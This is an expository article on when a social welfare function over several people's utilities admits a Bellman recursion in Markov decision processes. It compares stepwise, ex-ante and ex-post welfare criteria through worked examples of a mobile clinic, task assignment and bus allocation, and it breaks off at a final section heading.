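# The Bellman equation for social welfare: when a value function over several people's utilities can be computed recursively

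## Background: value functions, the Bellman equation and social welfare functions

The Bellman equation is the basic tool of planning under uncertainty. It sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next situation, which reduces a problem over an infinite future to a one-step calculation. A social welfare function, which comes from economics, takes a list of individual utilities and returns a single number that a planner can use to rank outcomes for a whole group.

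The Bellman equation and social welfare functions are both relevant when one decision-maker repeatedly acts on behalf of several people. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transit operator that divides spare buses each day between a city centre and a suburb. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes a health programme whose budget covers only some of its members at a time. Such a planner would like to judge policies by a welfare function and find the best one with the Bellman equation. Whether the planner can do both at once depends on the welfare function and on where it is applied in the calculation.

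### From rewards to value vectors

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the system is in some state $s$, the decision-maker takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system reached $s$.

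A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Such a policy is stationary because these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the date or the past. It is deterministic if, in each state, one action has probability 1.

Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the value function of a policy is the expected discounted total from a given starting state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define it in this way. Written out term by term, it is

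$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

With $n$ people, each person $i$ has a reward function $r_i$ and therefore a value function $V_i^\pi$, while the states, transition probabilities and policy are the same for everyone. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) use this setup in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* and call the people "beneficiaries" to distinguish those who receive the rewards from the agent that acts. The list $\mathbf{V}^\pi(s) = (V_1^\pi(s), \dots, V_n^\pi(s))$ is the value vector.

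A mobile clinic, for example, spends each day in one of two towns, North or South, and each evening its operator picks the town for the next day. A day in North is worth 18 units of utility to person 1 and 3 to person 2, while a day in South is worth 0 to person 1 and 15 to person 2. The discount factor is 1/2, which is far too low to be realistic but keeps the numbers round.

### The derivation, line by line

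Fix a stationary policy and one person $i$. The first step separates today's reward from the rest:

$$V_i^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_i(s_0,a_0) + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_i(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

This works because **rewards add up over time**: the total from today is today's reward plus $\gamma$ times a total of exactly the same form that starts tomorrow. Next, **expectation is linear**, so the average of the sum is the sum of the averages and the constant $\gamma$ moves outside:

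$$V_i^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_i(s_0,a_0) \mid s_0 = s\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_i(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The second expectation is an average over today's action and tomorrow's state. Since **the next state depends only on the present state and action**, and the same holds at every later step, once tomorrow's state $s'$ is known nothing about today helps to predict what comes after it. The expected total from tomorrow is then simply $V_i^\pi(s')$, and the result is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

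$$V_i^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^\pi(s')\right].$$

Suppose the clinic's operator tosses a fair coin every evening. Person 1's values are then 27 from North and 9 from South, and person 2's are 12 from North and 24 from South. The equation for North holds for both people, since $18 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 27 + \tfrac12 \cdot 9\right) = 27$ and $3 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 24\right) = 12$.

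The converse also holds. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) relies on a standard theorem that a value function obeys the Bellman equation for a given reward if and only if it is the expected discounted sum of that reward.

### The optimality equation and its guarantees

So far the policy was given. To find the best policy for a single reward $r$, replace the average over actions by a maximum:

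$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right\}.$$

With finitely many states and actions, this equation has exactly one solution, and choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy. That policy is deterministic, because randomizing yields an average of what the separate actions yield, which never exceeds the largest of them. It is stationary, because the maximum in state $s$ depends only on $s$ and what can follow it. It is also optimal from every starting state, so the planner need not know where the process will begin. Belomestny and colleagues add that policies that can use the entire history do no better.

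Value iteration computes $V^*$ by starting from any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. If two guesses $V$ and $V'$ differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, then for any one action the two right-hand sides differ by $\gamma$ times a probability-weighted average of those differences, which is at most $\gamma\delta$. Taking the maximum over actions cannot make the difference larger than this. Each update therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so the update is a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the equation has a unique solution and that value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

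Measuring error by its largest value over all states is useful in practice because the resulting guarantee holds uniformly for every initial state (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

In the clinic example, suppose the operator cares about person 1 alone. The best policy is to go to North from either town, which gives values of 36 from North and 18 from South. Value iteration starting from a guess of zero gives (18, 0), then (27, 9), then (31.5, 13.5). The largest error starts at 36 and halves each time, to 18, 9 and 4.5.

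The computation takes more rounds when the planner is more patient, meaning that $\gamma$ is closer to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable first guess, Belomestny and colleagues bound the error after $k$ rounds by $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 917 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An imperfect estimate still yields a decent policy, because acting on an estimate that is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ everywhere loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This second bound is often loose. After one round in the clinic example it is 36, but the policy based on the estimate is already optimal.

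*General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) credits the Bellman equation to Richard Bellman's work of 1957. It treats the equation as the linear case of a wider family, in which the value of a state is the expectation of a function, possibly non-linear, of the next reward and the next state's value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the rest of the planning theory to Ronald Howard and David Blackwell. Howard's policy iteration (1960) repeatedly solves for the value of a fixed policy and then improves the policy, reaching the optimum in finitely many rounds. Blackwell proved that an optimal stationary policy exists when the set of actions is finite.

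### Many people, one policy

Nothing in the derivation for a fixed policy depended on who receives the reward. It therefore holds for every person separately, and with a common discount factor the $n$ equations stack into one:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathbf{V}^\pi(s')\right].$$

Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) prove this vector equation in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* for the slightly larger class of policies whose rule may change with the date. The value on the right-hand side is then the value of the rest of the plan.

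The equation also keeps the same form when several agents act at the same time, with $a$ standing for the list of their actions and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of that list under their joint policy. The joint policy must stay fixed, however. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent can correctly treat the others as part of its environment while they are stationary, but not when they are learning too.

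The vector equation always holds, but taking the maximum is a problem because value vectors order policies only partially. As Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) note in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, one policy can be better for person 1 and worse for person 2. For a clinic that spends its first day in North, staying there produces the value vector (36, 6) and moving South for good produces (18, 18), and neither vector is larger than the other.

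One response is to keep every value function that some policy can attain, without choosing among them. Feinstein and colleagues show that the set of these functions satisfies a Bellman equation in which each side is a set. The solution is no longer unique, since the empty set also satisfies the equation, but the set of attainable value functions is the largest solution.

To choose a policy, the planner needs a welfare function $W$, and would like the single number $W(\mathbf{V}^\pi(s))$ to satisfy a Bellman equation too. By the theorem that Kulkarni and Neth use, this requires a reward $R(s,a)$ whose expected discounted sum equals welfare. This requirement is demanding because the same $R$ must work for every policy. For a single policy, one can always work backwards from the welfare numbers to rewards that fit them.

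A weighted sum of people's utilities can be computed recursively. Multiplying each person's Bellman equation by a weight $w_i$ and adding the results gives an ordinary Bellman equation with reward $\sum_i w_i r_i(s,a)$. *FairDICE* (2025), a paper on learning fair policies from recorded data, makes the same reduction and notes that standard methods do not apply when the welfare function $W$ is nonlinear. A nonlinear $W$ does not in general commute with averaging over random outcomes or with summing over time, so the order in which a planner applies the three operations matters.

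### The welfare functions

Hall and colleagues restate a classical theorem of social choice that gives a reason to summarize a group by a function of its members' utilities. Suppose a rule ranks at least three outcomes, whatever utilities people attach to them. Suppose it also places an outcome higher when everyone is better off in it, compares two outcomes only by how people fare in those two, and does not change abruptly when utilities change slightly. Then some continuous function of the individual utilities represents the ranking. The theorem does not specify the function's form, and the literature on sequential decisions uses a handful of candidates.

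Let $u = (u_1,\dots,u_n)$ be a list of positive utilities, and let $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ be the same numbers in ascending order.

| Welfare function | $W(u)$ | Shape | Inequality-averse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | $\sum_i u_i$ | linear | no |
| Power mean, $p<1$, $p \neq 0$ | $\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$ | concave | yes |
| Nash (geometric mean) | $\left(\prod_i u_i\right)^{1/n}$ | concave | yes |
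| Max-min | $\min_i u_i$ | concave, piecewise linear | weakly |
| Generalized Gini | $\sum_i w_i\, u_{(i)}$, with $w_1 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0$ and $\sum_i w_i = 1$ | concave, piecewise linear | yes, if the weights strictly fall |

The power means form a continuous family. At $p = 1$ the power mean is the plain average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. It tends to the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and to the minimum as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. For any given list of utilities, the power mean never falls as $p$ rises, and Kim and colleagues use this fact to search for a small set of policies that is nearly optimal at every $p$ up to 1. The generalized Gini family instead assigns weights to ranks, with the largest weight on whoever is worst off. It also ranges from the average, when the weights are equal, to max-min, when the lowest rank has a weight of 1.

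The Pigou-Dalton principle tests for inequality aversion. It concerns a transfer of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one that is smaller than the gap between them. Siddique and colleagues require that such a transfer raise welfare. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) and Cousins and colleagues require only that it not lower welfare, a standard that even the plain sum meets, because transfers leave it unchanged. Max-min always meets the weaker standard but not always the stricter one, because it rises when a sole worst-off person gains but doesn't change when the transfer is between people who are better off. A weighted sum with unequal weights can fail both, because its weights are attached to particular people regardless of how well off they are.

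Concavity means that the welfare of an average of two utility lists is at least the average of their welfares. The Gini function is concave because pairing the largest weight with the smallest utility gives the lowest total of any pairing, which makes $W$ a minimum of linear functions. The Nash function is often easier to handle as a sum of logarithms, $\sum_i \log u_i$, which ranks utility lists identically and is strictly concave. When one person's utility is near zero, a tiny change in it can change the geometric mean a great deal. Cousins and colleagues need the error in welfare to be at most a constant multiple of the error in the estimated values. They find that every Gini function meets this requirement, but the power means with $0 \le p < 1$ do not.

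Four policies for the clinic, all starting from a day in North, show how much the functions differ. The Gini weights are 2/3 for the worse-off person and 1/3 for the other.

| Policy after the first day | Value vector | Average | Nash | Power mean, $p=-1$ | Max-min | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always North | (36, 6) | **21.0** | 14.7 | 10.3 | 6 | 16.0 |
| Coin toss each evening | (27, 12) | 19.5 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 12 | 17.0 |
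| Alternate, South first | (24, 14) | 19.0 | **18.3** | 17.7 | 14 | 17.3 |
| Always South | (18, 18) | 18.0 | 18.0 | **18.0** | **18** | **18.0** |

The average is highest for staying North, Nash welfare for alternating, and the other three for moving South, though the Gini result depends on the weights. All four vectors lie on a straight line along which person 2 is never better off than person 1, so the Gini function is linear there and its maximum is at one of the two ends. Moving South gives the higher value when the worse-off person's weight exceeds 0.6, and staying North does when it is lower.

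The choice also depends on what the planner can know about people. In the scheme of Hall and colleagues, the sum requires gains and losses that are comparable between people, max-min requires only a judgement of who is worse off, and the Gini function requires both gains and levels on a common scale. Nash welfare doesn't require a common scale, but it does require a benchmark from which to measure each person's gain. If person 2's utilities are multiplied by ten, as if recorded in a smaller unit, the sum favours South and max-min favours North, reversing their earlier results. The Nash ranking of the four policies doesn't change.

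## Four ways to combine people, time and chance

A planner acting for several people under uncertainty sums utilities over time, takes an expectation over chance and applies $W$ across people. A nonlinear $W$ does not generally commute with the sum or the expectation, so the objective can depend on whether the planner applies $W$ before or after each one.

The three operations can be applied in six orders, which give only four distinct criteria because the sum and the expectation commute. Hall and colleagues label each criterion with three letters that list the operations from the outside in: S for the sum over time, E for the expectation, and C for $W$, which they write as a social cost function. The vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ lists people's utilities at step $t$.

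| Criterion | Formula | What $W$ evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise welfare (SEC) | $\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{r}_t)]$ | what happens at each step |
| Welfare of each step's expected outcome (SCE) | $\sum_t \gamma^t\, W(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}_t])$ | what people can expect at each step |
| Welfare of expected totals (CES) | $W\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t\right]\right)$ | what people can expect overall |
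| Expected welfare of realized totals (ECS) | $\mathbb{E}\left[W\left(\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t\right)\right]$ | what people end up with overall |

Hall and colleagues use a finite number of steps without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The list inside $W$ in the CES row is the value vector, so CES is $W(\mathbf{V}^\pi(s))$ from the previous section.

Welfare economists call a criterion ex ante if it evaluates expected utilities, as SCE and CES do, and ex post if it evaluates realized ones, as SEC and ECS do. When nothing is random, expected and realized utilities are the same, so SCE equals SEC and CES equals ECS. When there is only one step, SCE equals CES and SEC equals ECS.

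All four criteria give the same value when $W$ is a weighted sum, because a weighted sum can be exchanged with both the sum over time and the expectation. Every formula in the table then reduces to $\sum_i w_i V_i^\pi(s)$.

The two criteria that apply $W$ to totals have different names in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls CES the scalarization of the expected return (SER) and ECS the expectation of the scalarized return (ESR). The return is the discounted total, and scalarizing a list means turning it into one number. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), SER is the usual choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning and ESR in game theory.

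*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small problem in which a weighted sum, SER and ESR each lead to a different policy. Totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) for the three actions reproduce the paper's figures. Its $W$ is the sum of logarithms, which ranks lists by the product of their entries. A coin toss between the first and third actions has expected totals of (5, 5), and their product, 25, is the best result under SER. But the product of the realized totals is always 9, so the second action, with 16, is better under ESR. No weighted sum selects the second action, because when the weights add up to 1 it scores 4 and one of the other two scores at least 5.

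### A task to assign twice

Hall and colleagues illustrate all four criteria with a task that a controller assigns at each of two stages. An agent who gets the whole task bears a cost of 10, and the other bears nothing. If they split it, each bears 8, which raises the total cost from 10 to 16. The social cost is the larger of the two agents' costs, and lower is better. This is max-min welfare expressed in costs.

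| Policy | SEC | SCE | CES | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | **16** | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent 1 first, then agent 2 | 20 | 20 | **10** | **10** |
| A coin flip at each stage | 20 | **10** | **10** | 15 |
| One coin flip to decide who goes first | 20 | **10** | **10** | **10** |

Splitting gives each agent a cost of 8 at each stage and 16 in total, with no randomness, so all four figures are 16. When the agents take turns in a fixed order, the larger cost at each stage is 10, so SEC and SCE are 20. Each agent's total is 10, so CES and ECS are 10.

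With a separate coin flip at each stage, one agent always bears 10, so SEC stays at 20. Each agent's expected cost is 5 per stage, so SCE is 5 + 5 = 10. The expected totals are (10, 10), so CES is also 10. Half of the time the coin picks the same agent twice and that agent bears 20; otherwise both agents bear 10. ECS is therefore (20 + 10)/2 = 15. If a single flip decides the order instead, no agent is picked twice, so ECS falls to 10 and the other three values don't change.

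The two coin-flip policies give each agent the same chance of the task at each stage. SEC, SCE and CES depend only on these stage-by-stage probabilities, so they assign both policies the same value. ECS also depends on how the stages are correlated. If the social cost were the plain sum, it would be 32 for splitting and 20 for each of the other three policies under every criterion.

### What counts as fair

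Under SEC, a policy is fair if it treats people equally at every step, whatever happens, and later steps cannot make up for an unequal one. In the example, only splitting the task meets this standard, but it leaves each agent with a cost of 16, compared with 10 for taking turns. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) uses the term "timepoint-first" for schemes that combine across people at each moment and then over time. Such schemes cannot easily represent an advantage today offsetting a disadvantage yesterday.

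*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a taxi example. In three periods, the taxi can serve three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each. Nash welfare of the totals is highest for one ride in each, but stepwise Nash welfare is zero for all three plans because no single ride serves both neighbourhoods.

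Even so, Hall and colleagues suggest that people may find stepwise equality fairer and easier to understand, for instance when one household has power and its neighbour doesn't. A promise of extra electricity next week may not satisfy the household without power.

SCE requires equal prospects at each step, which a coin flip provides. Taking turns does not reduce the penalty under SCE, which is 20 both for a fixed rota and for giving agent 1 the task both times. CES requires only that expected totals be equal, so either a rota or a coin flip satisfies it. ECS requires the totals people actually end up with to be equal. Compensation over time counts towards this, but a fair chance of a better outcome does not.

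The choice between CES and ECS has divided welfare economists for decades. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose ECS because a policy can look fair under CES and be unfair every time someone runs it. In their example, one policy gives totals of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each person slightly less than 0.5. The first has the higher Nash welfare under CES, 0.5, but its realized Nash welfare is always 0. The 2014 survey similarly notes that a patient who goes through a medical treatment only once has reason to prefer ESR, because good averages over many runs don't help that patient.

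Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, adds an objection about rationality. Suppose a change in the climate will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones, at the other's expense, and nobody knows which. Each person's expected utility may be no lower than before, so an ex-ante criterion such as CES can rate the change as harmless. Yet it rates both possible results as much worse than no change. A planner who uses it would accept the risk while knowing that the outcome will be bad.

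The main argument against ECS comes from an example by Peter Diamond, which Fleurbaey discusses. A prize worth 4 can go straight to Ann, or a coin flip can decide between Ann and Bob. Either way, one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0, so ECS is the same for any $W$ that treats people alike. But most people would call the coin flip fairer, and max-min CES is higher for it, at 2 instead of 0. One reply, which Fleurbaey takes from John Broome, is that having had a fair chance is itself a benefit to Bob and belongs in his utility. This answers the objection to ECS only if the planner can measure that benefit.

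Fleurbaey also shows which version of ECS avoids the worst problems. The argument starts from three conditions:

- If one prospect is better than another in every possible state of the world, it is better overall.
- If everyone is certain to be equally well off, the planner follows people's expected utility.
- Without risk, more utility for everyone is better.

For continuous rankings, these conditions imply that the planner maximizes the expected value of the *equally distributed equivalent*, the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The power means, the geometric mean, max-min and the generalized Gini function all return this level, since they all satisfy $W(x,\dots,x) = x$. ECS with any of these functions therefore has the form that Fleurbaey's result requires.

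With a sum of logarithms, the planner can turn down a gamble that everyone would accept. Suppose the choice is between a coin toss that yields (1, 1) or (9, 9) and a certain (4, 4). None of these outcomes involves inequality, and the toss gives each person an expected utility of 5. The expected geometric mean of the toss is also 5, so ECS favours it. The expected sum of logarithms is about 2.2 for the toss and 2.8 for the certain outcome, so the planner rejects the toss. Fleurbaey's own proposal is also hard to apply in practice, because a planner can seldom evaluate one group separately from the rest, and present decisions may depend on the utilities of people who are already dead.

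The choice also affects what a planner can achieve. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to place a facility when people report their own locations and each person's cost is the distance to it. They consider only rules under which nobody can lower their expected cost by lying. On a line, a coin toss between the leftmost and rightmost reports makes the largest expected cost as low as possible. But no such rule can guarantee that the expected value of the largest cost is less than 1.5 times the optimum. With one person at each end of a street, the toss gives both the same expected cost as a facility in the middle, but one of them always travels the whole length.

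Planners can also use other criteria. Kim, Suh and colleagues apply one nonlinear function to each run's totals, take expectations, and then apply a second function to the results, so that both realized and expected utilities matter. Hall and colleagues mention that a planner could replace the sum over steps with the worst step, or the expectation with a measure that gives more weight to bad luck.

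### An ordering that holds for every policy

For most of the welfare functions in use, the four criteria stand in a fixed order. Suppose that $W$ is concave and *positively homogeneous*, which means that multiplying everyone's utility by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies welfare by $\lambda$. Then for any two lists of utilities,

$$W(u+v) = 2\,W\left(\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right) \ge W(u) + W(v).$$

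The equality uses homogeneity and the inequality uses concavity. A function with this property is *superadditive*. The same argument extends to longer sums, including infinite discounted sums if utilities are bounded and $W$ is continuous. The other ingredient is Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[W(X)] \le W(\mathbb{E}[X])$, which holds for any concave $W$. Together they give, for every policy,

$$\text{SEC} \le \text{SCE} \le \text{CES} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SEC} \le \text{ECS} \le \text{CES}.$$

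Each of the four inequalities takes one step:

- **SEC ≤ SCE.** Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{r}_t)] \le W(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}_t])$ at each $t$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add.
- **ECS ≤ CES.** Apply Jensen's inequality to the discounted totals. Fan and colleagues use this step to describe ECS as a lower bound on CES.
- **SEC ≤ ECS.** Along any one path, superadditivity and homogeneity give $W(\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t) \ge \sum_t W(\gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t W(\mathbf{r}_t)$. Take expectations.
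- **SCE ≤ CES.** Repeat the previous argument with $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}_t]$ in place of $\mathbf{r}_t$.

Either SCE or ECS can be larger. The figures in the task example are costs, so the inequalities all reverse. There, SCE is higher than ECS for the fixed rota (20 against 10) and lower for the separate coin flips (10 against 15).

The geometric mean is homogeneous but the sum of logarithms is not, so homogeneity depends on how one writes the welfare function. If one person receives 10 at each of two steps and $\gamma = 1$, the sum of logarithms is 4.6 under SEC and 3.0 under ECS, which breaks the order. Hall and colleagues warn that the product and logarithmic forms of Nash welfare, though equivalent at a single time, can lead to different plans when the planner adds them up over time. CES is the exception because it applies $W$ last, so any increasing transformation of $W$ leaves its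 ranking of policies unchanged.

The $\alpha$-fairness functions, which come from the study of communication networks, add up $v_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over people, or $\log v_i$ when $\alpha = 1$. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) converts them to homogeneous form by replacing the sums with power means of exponent $1-\alpha$.

The ordering can be used to bound the best ECS that any policy can achieve. The best attainable CES is an upper limit, and the best SEC is a lower limit. These limits can be far apart. The figures below are for the mobile clinic from the previous section, with max-min welfare, a discount factor of 1/2 and a first day in North.

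| Policy after the first day | SEC | SCE | CES | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always North | **6** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coin toss each evening | 4.5 | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| Alternate, South first | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Always South | 3 | 3 | **18** | **18** |

SEC ranks the four policies in the reverse order of CES and ECS. The worse-off person gets 3 from a day in North and nothing from a day in South, so North is always better when judged one day at a time, even though going South for good would triple the worse-off person's total. SCE favours the coin toss because the toss gives each person an expected 9 on every day after the first.

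### Which criteria have a Bellman equation

In an ordinary Bellman recursion, the best action in each state does not depend on what the policy does in other states that could occur at the same date. For a finite number of steps and a general nonlinear $W$, Hall and colleagues sort the criteria as follows.

| Criterion | Ordinary recursion? | Reason | What an optimal policy may need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
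| SEC | yes | $W$ turns each step's utilities into a single reward | state and date |
| SCE | no | $W$ links all the states that could occur at the same step | state and date |
| CES | no | $W$ comes after the sum over time | state and date |
| ECS | not on the original states | welfare depends on what people have already received | state, date and each person's total so far |

SCE is a sum of one term per step, but a recursion fails within each term because the best action in one state can depend on what the planner would have done in another, even though only one of those states will occur. Suppose that tomorrow will be wet or dry with equal probability, and that in either case the planner can give two people utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). Welfare is the smaller of their expected utilities. The best plan for a wet day is (10, 0) if the plan for a dry day is (0, 10), and (0, 10)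 if the plan for a dry day is (10, 0). In both cases, the expected utilities are (5, 5).

Backward induction still works if the planner chooses the actions for all states together. Let $\mu$ be the list of probabilities of being in each state at date $t$, and let $\mu P_\pi$ be the list for the next date when the planner uses the rule $\pi$ at date $t$. The best SCE value from that date on satisfies

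$$F_t(\mu) = \max_\pi \left\{ W\left(\sum_{s,a} \mu(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)\right) + \gamma\, F_{t+1}(\mu P_\pi) \right\}.$$

This is a Bellman equation whose state is a probability distribution. *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same kind of equation to control a very large population, where $\mu$ is the distribution of its members over the states. The drawback is a much larger state space. A problem with two states becomes one with a continuum of states, one for each probability between 0 and 1, and each further state in the original problem adds a dimension.

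In *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent*, Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2023) avoid searching this larger space. They minimize a sum, over steps, of convex functions of the probabilities of each state and action. This form covers SCE with a concave $W$ once the sign is changed. They note that classical Bellman equations fail for such objectives. Each round of their algorithm replaces the objective with a linear approximation around the current policy, adds a penalty for moving far from that policy, and solves the result by ordinary backward recursion. The next round starts from the new policy. If the functions are also Lipschitz, meaning that small changes in the probabilities cause at most proportionally small changes in value, the gap to the optimum after $K$ rounds is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{K}$.

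### Four criteria for the same buses

Hall and colleagues compare the four criteria in a simulation of the transit operator mentioned at the start. The operator has 13 buses: six normally serve the city, three normally serve the suburb, and four are spares. City demand switches at random between moderate and high from day to day, while suburban demand is constant. Each bus in service has a 2% chance of needing maintenance the next day if it serves the city and a 1% chance if it serves the suburb.

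A zone's utility for the day is the reduction in waiting time per traveller multiplied by the number of travellers. Before the operator assigns any spare buses, a 60-minute round trip means an average wait of 5 minutes in the city and 10 in the suburb. One extra bus saves each city traveller about 0.7 minutes and each suburban traveller 2.5, but the city has more travellers.

The simulation covers seven days and 1,000 runs. When the operator maximizes the sum of the two zones' utilities, the four criteria necessarily give the same result, and the city gets more of the spares. Max-min welfare narrows the gap between the zones under every criterion, but the daily decisions differ across criteria.

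Under SEC, the operator equalizes the zones' gains each day. High demand in the city makes each city bus more valuable, so the city needs fewer buses to match the suburb's gain, and the suburb gets more buses on the days when the city is busiest. Both zones finish the week with less accumulated utility than under the other criteria. Under CES and SCE, the operator instead gives the city more buses when demand is high and compensates the suburb when demand is moderate. Expected totals for the week are nearly equal.

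That compensation depends on moderate days occurring. In a typical week, with high demand on about a quarter of the days, CES and SCE leave the zones close to equal. In a week of uninterrupted high demand, they leave a large gap because the suburb never gets the moderate days on which it was due to catch up. Under ECS, the operator tracks what each zone has already gained and corrects for it during the week, so the final gap is much smaller in both kinds of week. The simulation uses a single demand model and only two zones, so the differences may vary in size in other systems. Their direction follows from the definitions, because only ECS rewards the operator for correcting an unlucky week after it has begun.

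## Welfare computed at each step: the case in which the equation holds

Stepwise welfare (SEC) is the easiest of the four criteria to compute, because $W$ turns each step's utilities into an ordinary reward:

$$R(s,a) = W\big(r_1(s,a), \dots, r_n(s,a)\big).$$

SEC is the expected discounted sum of this reward, so the derivation of the Bellman equation works exactly as it did for one person. The best policy solves

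$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ W(\mathbf{r}(s,a)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right\}.$$

$W$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, and need not be concave, smooth or even continuous, because the recursion never applies it to a sum over time or to an average over future states. The planner evaluates $W$ once for each state and action before the recursion starts, and the recursion uses only the resulting numbers. For the same reason, Hall and colleagues note that finding the best policy under SEC is always a linear program, whichever social cost function the designer chooses.

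With max-min welfare, for example, a day in North is worth 3 to the clinic's operator and a day in South is worth 0. Starting from a guess of zero, value iteration gives (3, 0), then (4.5, 1.5), then (5.25, 2.25). The true values are (6, 3), and the largest error halves each round, as it did when the operator cared only about person 1. Again, one deterministic, stationary policy is optimal from either town.

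These guarantees rest on four conditions:

- The reward $R$ is bounded. With finitely many states and actions, this means that $W$ must be finite for every list of utilities that can occur. The sum of logarithms fails in the clinic example because person 1 gets 0 from a day in South, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The geometric mean is 0 there and causes no difficulty.
- $R$ depends only on the current state and action. It cannot depend on what people received earlier, unless the state records it, or on what the planner will do later.
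- A single constant discount factor below 1 applies to welfare at every step. People's own discount factors do not appear in the formula.
- The objective is the expected discounted sum of $R$. A planner who ranks policies by their worst step, for instance, needs a different equation.

### Random utilities

People's utilities may be random even after the planner has chosen an action. For one person, it is harmless to replace a random reward by its mean. With a nonlinear $W$, the planner must apply $W$ to each possible outcome first and then average:

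$$R(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[W(\mathbf{r}_t) \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right], \quad\text{not}\quad W\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a]\big).$$

Suppose one action yields utilities of (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability and another always yields (4, 4). Under max-min welfare, the correct rewards are 0 and 4, so the second action is better at this step. Averaging each person's utility before taking the minimum gives 5 and 4, which reverses the choice. For a concave welfare function $W$, Jensen's inequality implies that averaging first never understates the reward and often overstates it.

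This mistake is hard to notice because the incorrect reward is also a bounded function of the state and action, so it has its own Bellman equation and value iteration converges to a solution. That solution maximizes neither SEC nor SCE. It differs from SCE because SCE averages over all the states that could occur at a given date as well as over the outcomes in each one.

Each person's mean utility is therefore not enough to compute the reward. An action that yields (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability has the same means as the gamble above, but its max-min reward is 5 instead of 0. The planner also needs to know how people's utilities vary together. A learning algorithm that observes utilities one step at a time can account for this by applying $W$ to each observed list before averaging.

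### A social choice MDP

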